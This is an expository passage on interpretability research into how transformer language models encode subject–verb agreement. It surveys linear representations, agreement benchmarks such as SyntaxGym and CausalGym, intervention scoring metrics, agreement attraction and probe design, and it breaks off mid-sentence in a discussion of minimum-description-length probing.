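# Linear maps and subject–verb agreement in transformer language models

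## Subject–verb agreement and what a linear map could recover

Subject–verb agreement is the rule that an English present-tense verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, mostly follow this rule although nobody programmed it into them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, have used agreement as a test case for about a decade. A network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numerical values, and these must encode the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural). In much of their work, researchers have tried to determine whether a linear map, roughly a weighted sum of those values, is enough to find and change the grammatical number, or whether this takes a more flexible, nonlinear map.

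### One sentence, and what it demands

In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb has to agree with "key". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would produce "are" instead. A noun like "cabinets", which stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, break subject–verb agreement into three steps. A model has to recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where it predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form. They add that simple Markov models cannot do this because they predict from a fixed number of preceding words, while the subject may be any distance back.

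Nearly every current language model is a transformer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the relevant parts of one, Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole. It then looks up each token in a table of about 50,000 entries to get a vector, a list of 512 values. "Key" and "keys" have separate entries, so for most nouns the vector can already encode grammatical number. "Deer" has the same entry in the singular and the plural, so the model has to get the number from a neighbouring word, such as "one" in "one deer".

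Each layer then adds something to each token's vector. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state, and the running total from the first layer to the last is the token's residual stream. With $h_j^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $j$ after layer $\ell$,

$$h_j^{\ell} = h_j^{\ell-1} + a_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell},$$

where $a_j^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_j^{\ell}$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

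Only attention heads move information from one token to another. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. An MLP processes each token separately, using matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

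After "The key to the cabinets", the model has to predict "is" from the vector at the final token, "cabinets", which is the attractor. That vector may well encode two grammatical numbers at once, plural for "cabinets" and singular for the subject, "key", three tokens earlier. A method that looks for "number" in the vector can easily pick up the wrong one.

Solinsky and Pakhomov start from a hypothesis about how a subject's number reaches the verb prediction, using "The man I saw yesterday" as their example. The vector for "man" has a component that marks it as singular, and an attention head re-encodes that component in its value vector for "man". The query at "yesterday" matches the key at "man", so the head copies the singular component to "yesterday". The head's output matrix then turns "singular noun" into something closer to "singular verb next". The unembedding vectors of "is", "says"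 and "does" share this new component, which raises their scores. Solinsky and Pakhomov expect complications, such as several components that mark number and several heads that carry them. Even without these complications, the singular component is a different vector at each stage, because each matrix transforms it.

### What makes a map linear

A map $f$ is linear if $f(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha f(x) + \beta f(y)$ for all vectors $x, y$ and scalars $\alpha, \beta$. In practice, applying a linear map means multiplying by a matrix. Adding a fixed vector afterwards makes the map affine, but researchers mostly call such maps linear too.

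The simplest case is a direction, a vector $a$ of length one, which gives each hidden state $h$ a single value $a \cdot h$. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, and positive values meant plural and negative values singular. The state $h = (3, 1)$ has $a \cdot h = 2.6$, so it counts as plural. Its projection onto the direction is $2.6a = (1.56, 2.08)$. Subtracting the projection from $h$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose value is zero. Subtracting it twice from $h$ leaves $(-0.12, -3.16)$, whose value is $-2.6$, so the state now counts as singular, and its component perpendicular to $a$ is unchanged.

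A rotation expresses the whole hidden state in new axes and preserves all lengths and angles. After a suitable rotation, the first coordinate is exactly $a \cdot h$, so an experimenter can overwrite that coordinate and rotate back. An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the hidden state. It keeps straight lines straight, and its inverse restores the original, but it does not generally preserve angles.

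The best direction for reading grammatical number need not be the best direction for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a linear classifier's weights and a vector added to a hidden state are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. Suppose the classifier weights are $w = (1, 1)$ and the displacement from singular to plural is $v = (1, 1)$. If we double the scale of the first axis, the displacement becomes $(2, 1)$, but the weights have to become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same readings. The two vectors now point in different directions, although the hidden states carry the same information.

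A nonlinear map can also bend space. Suppose singular nouns sat in a clump around the origin in the first two coordinates, and plural nouns in a ring around the clump. No straight line separates them, but the quantity $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ does. A map that adds this quantity to a third coordinate is invertible, because the quantity can be subtracted again. If the third coordinate originally varied little, a flat plane then divides singular from plural. But a flexible enough map may create the distinction itself instead of revealing one already in the model.

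### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether anyone needs the more flexible kind of map depends on how models store information. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of their hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing a hidden state as a sum of concept vectors, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. The state at "cabinets" could then include one vector for "this noun is plural" and another for "the subject is singular", and a linear map could tell them apart as long as the two point in different enough directions.

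Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning varies between papers. The strong reading, that every feature a network uses is a direction, looks false, because researchers have found concentric codes for token position in a type of recurrent network and circular codes for the days of the week in transformers. A linear map can still isolate the plane that a circle lies in, but one direction is not enough to represent the circle. The weak reading, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of inputs. A claim about agreement might be that in Pythia-1b, after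 layer 8, at the last token, over sentences with one prepositional phrase, the number of the subject lies along a direction.

There are decent reasons to expect this to hold. The best one applies to the very end of the network. If $h$ is the last vector before the unembedding matrix and $u_{\text{is}}$ and $u_{\text{are}}$ are that matrix's vectors for the two verbs, the definition of softmax gives

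$$\log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}).$$

A direction that controls "is" against "are" exists at the final layer by construction, whatever the model has learned. The empirical question is whether the corresponding directions for "has" and "have", or "walks" and "walk", point roughly the same way. Lee and colleagues list two studies of Llama 2 7B that report a linear representation of plurality at the final layer.

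The arguments for why models would store information linearly are weaker. Attention heads and MLPs both start by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so they can easily use linearly stored information. Lee and colleagues regard that explanation as largely speculative. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) argue in *CausalGym* that the residual stream is a bottleneck, so anything in the input that affects the output must be present in at least one token's stream at every layer. They conclude that one direction should be enough for a binary feature, but this step assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The bottleneck shows that the information is present, not that it lies along a line, and a binary feature in the clump-and-ring form above would be equally consistent with it.

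However, the existing proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and there is no settled explanation for this mismatch. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists the drift of directions across layers among the practical limits of the hypothesis, and Yao, Boguraev and colleagues observed this drift in agreement. In Pythia-1b, a single dimension could carry the number feature, but the dimension appeared to change from layer to layer, apparently because the MLPs kept adding number information to the residual stream. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) raise the more general concern that building linearity into the method rules out structures that may be real. They write that rotations should suffice for analysing a network if the hypothesis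 is right, but that some features will need invertible nonlinear maps if it is wrong.

A linear method can also fail because the experimenter is looking for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that tried to read each square as "black" or "white" were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the labels were changed to "mine" or "yours".

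Grammatical number may pose a mild version of the same problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and that adding them did the reverse, while the corresponding singular features had less effect. They read this as a privative code, in which plural is marked and singular is the default. Such a code is still linear, but deleting the component and reversing its sign are different experiments, because deletion alone would turn a plural subject into a singular one.

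### Readable, controllable, route identified

Papers on agreement often conflate three claims of different strength. Subject number is *readable* at a hidden state if some map of that state correctly classifies the subject as singular or plural. It is *controllable* there if changing the state along a direction changes the verb. The *route* from subject to verb is identified only when someone can name the parts of the network that pick up the number, carry it and turn it into a verb form, and show that these parts account for the behaviour.

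Information that can be read from a network does not necessarily affect its output, because a network may hold information that it never uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features active on plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb when altered.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small experiment that shows the difference between decoding information from a model and finding where the model uses it. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on templated agreement sentences. A classifier could read subject number from the model with at least 99 per cent accuracy, but this did not show where the model used that information. To find out, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another. Copying just after the embedding recovered none of the effect on the verb,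 while copying just after the second layer's attention recovered all of it. In three of four training runs, blocking the single attention link from subject to verb in that layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the earlier layer, and the model failed only when the link was blocked in both layers.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also reports control in much larger models, with tests ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. The intervention switches the verb between singular and plural by reflecting the last token's hidden state across one axis, as in the subtract-it-twice example above. The reflection is linear, but the rule for when to apply it is not, because the procedure leaves the state alone if the model gives a low total probability to "is", "are", "was"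 and "were".

The strength of this evidence depends on where the change is made. Right before the unembedding matrix, the softmax formula guarantees that some direction will shift the prediction between singular and plural verb forms. There is no such guarantee at the subject noun in an early layer, so success there is better evidence that later layers get the subject's grammatical number from that direction.

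Neither result shows the route by which number reached the token. A linear map of one hidden state uses only the state of one token after one layer, and the model could have reached that state in more than one way. The singular mark at "cabinets" could have come directly from "key" through one attention head, or by way of "to" through two. Linear maps at many places, used alongside other tools, can help find the route, but one map at one place can show at most that number can be read or controlled there. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about erasure experiments, which can establish that a model uses a concept without establishing how. Even detailed tracing can be incomplete. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues recovered most of Pythia-1b's agreement behaviour from 18 neurons and one attention head, but they don't call this the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons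 at the preposition also carry number.

### Why agreement

Subject–verb agreement is appealing partly because the variable has two values and the rule is known, so an experimenter can say in advance what a successful intervention should do, such as change "is" to "are", and then check whether it did. With a concept like honesty, people could argue about whether the output had changed in the right way.

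Agreement also yields minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one respect. Changing "The key to the cabinets" to "The keys to the cabinets" changes the correct verb from singular to plural. The difference between the two hidden states at the same token should mostly reflect number, although a single pair always includes some unrelated differences. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one feature that seemed to track plural nouns for humans, such as "children", rather than plural nouns in general.

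An attractor, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", distinguishes a model that follows the grammar from one that matches the verb to the nearest noun. Without an attractor, as in "The key is", both models give the same answer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that this is why linguists take agreement as evidence about hierarchical structure: the verb agrees with the head of the subject phrase, wherever the head appears in the sentence.

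With an attractor of this kind, a model could still pass by always matching the verb to the first noun, because "key" is also the first noun in the sentence. Sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" rule out this shortcut, because the verb inside the relative clause agrees with the second noun.

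## How the agreement tests are built and scored

In 2016 researchers tested agreement on sentences from Wikipedia. They have since moved towards sentences that a program assembles from templates, partly to rule out shortcuts such as matching every verb to the first noun.

### Wikipedia sentences and nonsense sentences

For *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They cut each sentence off just before the verb and trained a network to classify the missing verb as singular or plural. One of the harder items contains "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive is", with three plural nouns between "ratio" and its verb. The correct answer is the number of the original verb, so nobody has to identify the subject to make an item.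 They kept 90 per cent of the items for testing to have enough examples of rare constructions.

Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before transformers. It made errors on only 0.83 per cent of the test items. But a version that received only the common nouns, in order, made errors on 4.2 per cent, so most natural sentences hardly test grammar. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones. In sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause, 9.9 per cent with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and 25 per cent when that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

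Natural sentences also contain clues from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could get the verb right by learning that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by replacing each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical features. They made nine nonsense versions of each original and required at least three words between the two words that agree. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find".

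Linzen and colleagues found that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on hard items. Gulordava and colleagues tuned an LSTM more carefully, and it scored 81 per cent on the original English sentences and 74 per cent on the nonsense versions. A model that predicts from the four preceding words scored 43 per cent on the nonsense versions, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

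The English set was small, however, with 41 originals and only two constructions. One construction, illustrated by the "stays … finds" item, tests agreement between two joined verbs, so a model could copy the form of the first verb without finding the subject. On those items, the LSTM did better on nonsense (82.5 per cent) than on the originals (67.5), apparently because some originals were ambiguous. In the other construction, a clause separates a subject from its verb, and accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent on the originals to 68.7 on nonsense. The nonsense words therefore lowered accuracy on actual subject–verb agreement by about 21 points, three times the gap in the overall average.

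### Constructed pairs

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) records another objection to these results, that the networks might be giving every verb the number of the first noun. Constructed sentences can test this directly. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, covering agreement and two other grammatical phenomena. A typical pair is "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability.

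For each template with two nouns, Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of singular and plural. The combinations where the nouns match can expose errors such as always choosing a plural verb after two nouns, even though they look easy. Marvin and Linzen also included sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is not the subject of "smiles". Their LSTM got 99 per cent of those items right, which is evidence against it simply matching the verb to the first noun, but matching the verb to the nearest noun would also give the right answer. Neither shortcut works for both verbs in "The farmer that the parents love swims", because the first noun gives the wrong form of "love" and the nearest noun gives the wrong form of "swims".

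The choice of verb also affects the result. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) reports that Marvin and Linzen noticed that recurrent networks inflected "be" correctly more often than "swim", and that they attributed this to how common the verbs are.

### From SyntaxGym to CausalGym

Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *SyntaxGym*, put a collection of such tests on an online platform. The tests come from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use them, most recently in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026). Each test suite covers one phenomenon and usually has 20 to 30 items, most of them in four versions. One item from the suite on agreement across a prepositional phrase is:

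- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

SyntaxGym compares the surprisals of words. A word's surprisal is $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$, so an improbable word has a high surprisal. To pass one example item, a model must give "is" a lower surprisal than "are" after "The author near the senators" and a higher one after "The authors near the senator". *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020) notes that a model therefore can't pass through a general preference for plural verbs. Random guessing would satisfy both conditions about a quarter of the time.

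The second noun in this item always has the opposite number from the subject. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) describes the same policy for all its suites with modifiers, which it adapted from this collection. The mismatch makes the items hard, but a classifier trained on such items could detect the number of the second noun, "senators", and answer with the opposite.

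In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues wanted instead to compare methods that change a model's behaviour by changing its hidden states. Some of these methods need hundreds of training examples, but a SyntaxGym suite has fewer than 50 items. They also needed pairs of grammatical sentences with different subjects. The first two sentences above differ only in the verb, so comparing them cannot show how a change in the subject affects the verb.

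Arora and colleagues therefore dropped the two ungrammatical versions, cut the others off before the verb, and treated the verb as the expected output. They then turned the subject, preposition, second noun and verb into slots. All items in a suite have the same layout, so a program can take the subject from one item, the preposition from another and the second noun from a third. Ten options in each of those three slots would give 1,000 sentence beginnings. They removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful English.

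To make a pair, the program first picks two different types, say singular for the first sentence and plural for the second. It fills the subject slots with "author" and "authors" and sets the expected verbs to "is" and "are". Then it draws one option for every other slot and uses it in both sentences:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

The second sentence was not in the original item, which had "senator" after "authors". Keeping the second noun fixed matters for interchange interventions. In these, an experimenter replaces part of the hidden state from one sentence (the base) with the same part from another (the source) and lets the model continue. If that part encoded only the number of "senators", the swap would change nothing, because the number is the same in both sentences. But "senators" is now an attractor only in the sentence with "author",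 where the two nouns differ in number. Results for a set of such pairs therefore mix sentences with and without an attractor.

For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs, then doubled them to 400 and 100 examples by swapping base and source. No test sentence appears in the training set, but individual words can appear in both. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, used stricter splits, in which the subjects, attractors and verbs in the test set never occur in the training set. This prevents a method from succeeding just by learning what to do after a particular word, such as "author".

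CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 from SyntaxGym and a new one on gendered pronouns. Only three of them test number agreement between a subject and its verb:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard/guards behind the managers → is/are |
| Subject relative clause | The guard/guards that hated the manager → is/are |
| Object relative clause | The guard/guards that the customers hated → is/are |

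In all three templates, the subject is also the first noun, so a direction that encodes "the first noun is plural" would score as well as one that encodes "the subject is plural". More sentences from the same templates would not help tell the two apart, but testing the verb inside the relative clause would.

### Scoring an intervention

CausalGym's score for an intervention is the log odds-ratio. Let $b$ be the base sentence and $s$ the source, with expected verbs $y_b$ and $y_s$. If $p$ gives the model's probabilities before the intervention and $p^*$ those after it, the score is

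$$\ln\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right).$$

Suppose the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators". Before the intervention, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, so the odds of "is" to "are" are 0.6/0.1 = 6. Afterwards it gives them 0.15 and 0.45, so the odds of "are" to "is" are 0.45/0.15 = 3. The log odds-ratio is ln(6 × 3) ≈ 2.9. A score of zero means that the intervention did not change the relative odds of the two verbs, and a negative score means that it shifted them further toward "is".

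A score of 2.9 does not guarantee that the model now prefers "are". If the probabilities of "is" and "are" went from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.75 and 0.15, the score would also be about 2.9, or ln(90 × 0.2), but the model would still prefer "is". The score also ignores the probabilities of all other words. Final probabilities of 0.0003 for "are" and 0.0001 for "is" would count the same as 0.45 and 0.15, although the model would have almost stopped predicting either verb.

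Scores are also hard to compare across models. If an intervention made a model behave exactly as it does on the source sentence, the score would be the model's preference for "is" on the base sentence plus its preference for "are" on the source sentence. Interventions on a model with stronger preferences can therefore score higher.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the model gives the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Here the algorithm is simply "use the verb form that matches the subject's number", with the number taken from the source. For $N$ interventions,

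$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's output}_i = \text{algorithm's output}_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the model's output is whichever of the two verb forms has the higher probability, the first example above is a success and the one that ends at 0.75 and 0.15 is a failure. IIA discards the size of the change. Final probabilities of 0.31 for "are" and 0.30 for "is" count as much as 0.90 and 0.01.

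IIA is also hard to interpret when the model makes mistakes. Pythia-31m, a small model in the family that Arora and colleagues studied, gets 77 per cent of CausalGym's prepositional-phrase examples right. In these pairs, the source's verb form is always the wrong one for the base, so an intervention that did nothing would have an IIA of 23 per cent, because the model's existing mistakes would count as successes. An intervention that perfectly reproduced the model's behaviour on the source would reach only 77 per cent.

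An experimenter can avoid both problems by keeping only the pairs in which the model gets both sentences right. For Pythia-31m, this would remove between 23 and 46 per cent of the pairs, depending on how often the model gets both sentences in a pair wrong. But the model may have followed the attractor in many of the removed sentences, which would be particularly useful for studying how the two nouns compete. A high IIA on the remaining pairs shows that the intervention works where the model already follows the subject. Arora and colleagues describe no such filter, although they mark the tasks on which a model's accuracy is below 60 per cent.

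For each layer, the headline score takes the intervention's largest average effect at any part of the sentence, then averages these maxima over all layers and all 29 tasks. A method that trains its direction on the model's own outputs scores highest. But only about a tenth of the tasks test subject–verb agreement, and neither the log odds-ratio nor IIA shows whether an intervention used the model's normal pathway or disturbed other information.

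### Attraction differs by construction and by the subject's number

People also make mistakes with attractors, an effect psycholinguists call agreement attraction. Readers find "The key to the cabinets were rusty" more acceptable than "The key to the cabinet were rusty", and read the verb faster in the first sentence, although both are ungrammatical.

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested for it in eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters, using sentences from an earlier reading experiment. One set had prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was". The other had object relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer wants", where the distracting noun comes before the subject of the tested verb.

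Their regression estimates can be converted into the models' average preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, which the table gives in bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds of the correct form.

| Construction | Subject of the tested verb | Other noun has the same number | Other noun has the opposite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | Singular | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | Plural | 5.6 | 5.3 |
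| Object relative clause | Singular | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Object relative clause | Plural | 7.3 | 7.6 |

In sentences with a prepositional phrase and a singular subject, a plural attractor cut the odds in favour of the correct verb from about 150 to 1 to about 30 to 1. With a plural subject, a singular attractor made little difference. This is close to the human pattern, in which attraction appears reliably only with singular subjects and ungrammatical verbs. Object relative clauses gave different results, which a study using only prepositional phrases would have missed. In these clauses, a mismatched attractor reduced the advantage of the correct verb by one bit with singular subjects and not at all with plural ones. Results also varied between models, and none reproduced the human pattern.

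The two sets also used different kinds of verb, forms of "be" in the first and verbs like "want" in the second, so differences in the table could come from the construction, the verb or both. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested small Pythia models at different points in training, using items such as "The athletes near the bike know". Early on, the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject, and with most other verbs they preferred the plural form, such as "know". In both cases the models had learned which form was more common in the training text. The table shows the same preferences, for the singular with "was" and "were" and for the plural with verbs like "want", so word frequency may partly explain them.

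Average accuracy hid these early preferences. A model that always chooses "is" gets every singular item right and every plural item wrong, which averages to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Later in training, the models became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. Accuracy on "be" then rose for most plural subjects but fell for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and the overall average largely hid these changes too.

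Attractors still cause errors in more recent models. Studdiford and Misra tested two Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on sentences with up to three prepositional phrases, each containing an attractor. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose.

The effects of interventions also vary with the grammatical construction. When Arora and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at one place in Pythia-14m with the one from the source sentence, the log odds-ratio was 3.3 for prepositional phrases, 2.1 for object relatives and 1.9 for subject relatives. In Pythia-70m the scores were 5.0, 3.4 and 4.3, which reverses the order of the two relative clauses. Each score averages swaps from singular to plural and from plural to singular, so an intervention that worked well in one direction and poorly in the other could score the same as one that worked moderately well in both.

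## What probes can read out

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as subject number, from a model's hidden states without changing the model. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on the internal states of an LSTM. They used the probes to follow the subject's number through a sentence and to find where the network corrupted it before an agreement error.

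For two labels, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the threshold $b$. A multilayer probe puts a nonlinear step in between:

$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w_2 \cdot g(W_1 h)\big).$$

Here $W_1$ is a matrix and $g$ replaces negative values with zero. With more than two labels, softmax replaces $\sigma$. For hidden states with 512 entries, the linear probe has 513 parameters, while a multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 513,000. The larger probe could separate a clump of singular nouns from a surrounding ring of plural ones, which no linear probe can do.

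### What high accuracy on subject number shows

Probing for number at the subject noun is almost too easy, because a probe can get it from the identity of the word, "key" or "keys", before the model has processed it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear and multilayer probes at every layer of 25 models to predict inflection, which includes tense as well as singular and plural. For English, the linear probes were roughly 90 to 100 per cent accurate at every layer. The models therefore keep each word's own inflection to the end, but this doesn't show whether the number of "key" has reached the position where the model predicts the verb.

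A probe at the last token before the verb tests more, but only if no other cues predict the answer, and natural text contains many such cues. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) builds an agreement probe for Pythia models from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. On that data, always guessing the more common label is right 66.9 per cent of the time, and a lexical baseline is right 84.7 per cent. A probe with 90 per cent accuracy would beat that baseline by only about five points.

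*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) uses template sentences in which the subject is the only clue to the verb's number. It trains one probe to predict the required number from the hidden state at the gap where the verb has been hidden, and a second to predict a verb's number from the verb's own hidden state. The second probe made fewer errors in models that had seen the verb form more often during training, while the first probe's accuracy stayed the same. Errors by one probe or the other accounted for a large part of the models' agreement errors. A model may therefore have the subject's number available at the gap and still choose the wrong verb because it has not learned that "swims" is singular.

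### How powerful a probe should be

If a multilayer probe beats a linear one on subject number, the model may encode number nonlinearly, or the larger probe may have learned the task from its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks to distinguish these explanations. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

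The experiment used ELMo, a recurrent language model, with part-of-speech tagging as the real task and random tags as the control. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. The multilayer probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra capacity raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task, but by 21.6 on the control. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

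In this experiment, the multilayer probe often labelled words like "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, although they count as singular proper nouns. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined a sign of plurality with a separate sign of being a name.

Control tasks work less well for subject number in a small set of templates. Suppose the templates use 20 noun forms, and "key", "keys", "author" and the rest each get a random label. The model has 512 dimensions in which to place 20 vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, some direction will produce any labelling of them, so even a linear probe at the noun could score 100 per cent on the control task. Its selectivity would be zero although number might be perfectly linear. It is simpler to hold out nouns, as Studdiford and Misra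 did, because memorised labels are useless for words that the probe has never seen. (Arora and colleagues later adapted control tasks to compare interventions.)

Selectivity is more informative on natural text, which has a larger vocabulary. Li and Subramani found values of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, and linear probes were on average more selective than multilayer ones, though the difference varied a lot between models and languages. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective probe. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states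 cannot contain random labels. In a sense they can, because a hidden state that identifies a word also determines the label the experimenter assigned to it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole preference for weak probes. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

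$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the initial uncertainty and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average surprisal at the correct label. If half the subjects are plural, $H(T)$ is one bit. A linear probe with an average surprisal of 0.3 bits shows that the hidden state contains at least 0.7 bits about subject number. If a multilayer probe gets the surprisal down to 0.1, there must be at least 0.9 bits. Both statements are true, and the second is closer to the real value, so on this view one should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues see nothing wrong with memorisation either, as learning a language involves a lot of it.

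This seems correct as an argument about information, and, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, it makes the experiment unnecessary. The words "The key to the cabinets" already determine the subject's number. If no two sentence beginnings lead to exactly the same hidden state, a powerful enough probe could work out the beginning from the state at "cabinets" and then find the subject. The state would therefore carry one full bit about the subject's number at every layer after the first round of attention, even in a network with random weights. They conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, but they don't define what makes it easy.

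Ease of extraction matters for linear maps too, because the next layer's attention heads and MLP are small compared with an unlimited probe. They probably can't make much use of grammatical number that only a huge classifier can recover. This favours simple probes, but not specifically linear ones, because a few more layers can also compute nonlinear functions.

### Two compromises

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed plotting probes' accuracy against their complexity and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both. Rewarding simplicity alone gives absurd results, because on part-of-speech tagging the simplest probes did best on vectors that encode only which word it is, and worse on those from BERT, an early transformer that reads the whole sentence at once. The task was too easy, since a dictionary lookup tags 86 per cent of English words correctly.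 On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on, BERT was clearly ahead.

By that standard, subject number at the last token is a good probing task if the templates vary the two nouns independently. Looking up "cabinets" then gives no information about whether "key" is singular or plural, so a dictionary would be right half the time. *Pareto Probing* uses the rank of the probe's weight matrix as one measure of complexity, but rank can't distinguish between linear probes here. With two labels, every linear probe reduces to a single direction, so linear probes can differ only in the size and orientation of their weights.

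Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if the recipient already has the hidden states. In their online version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

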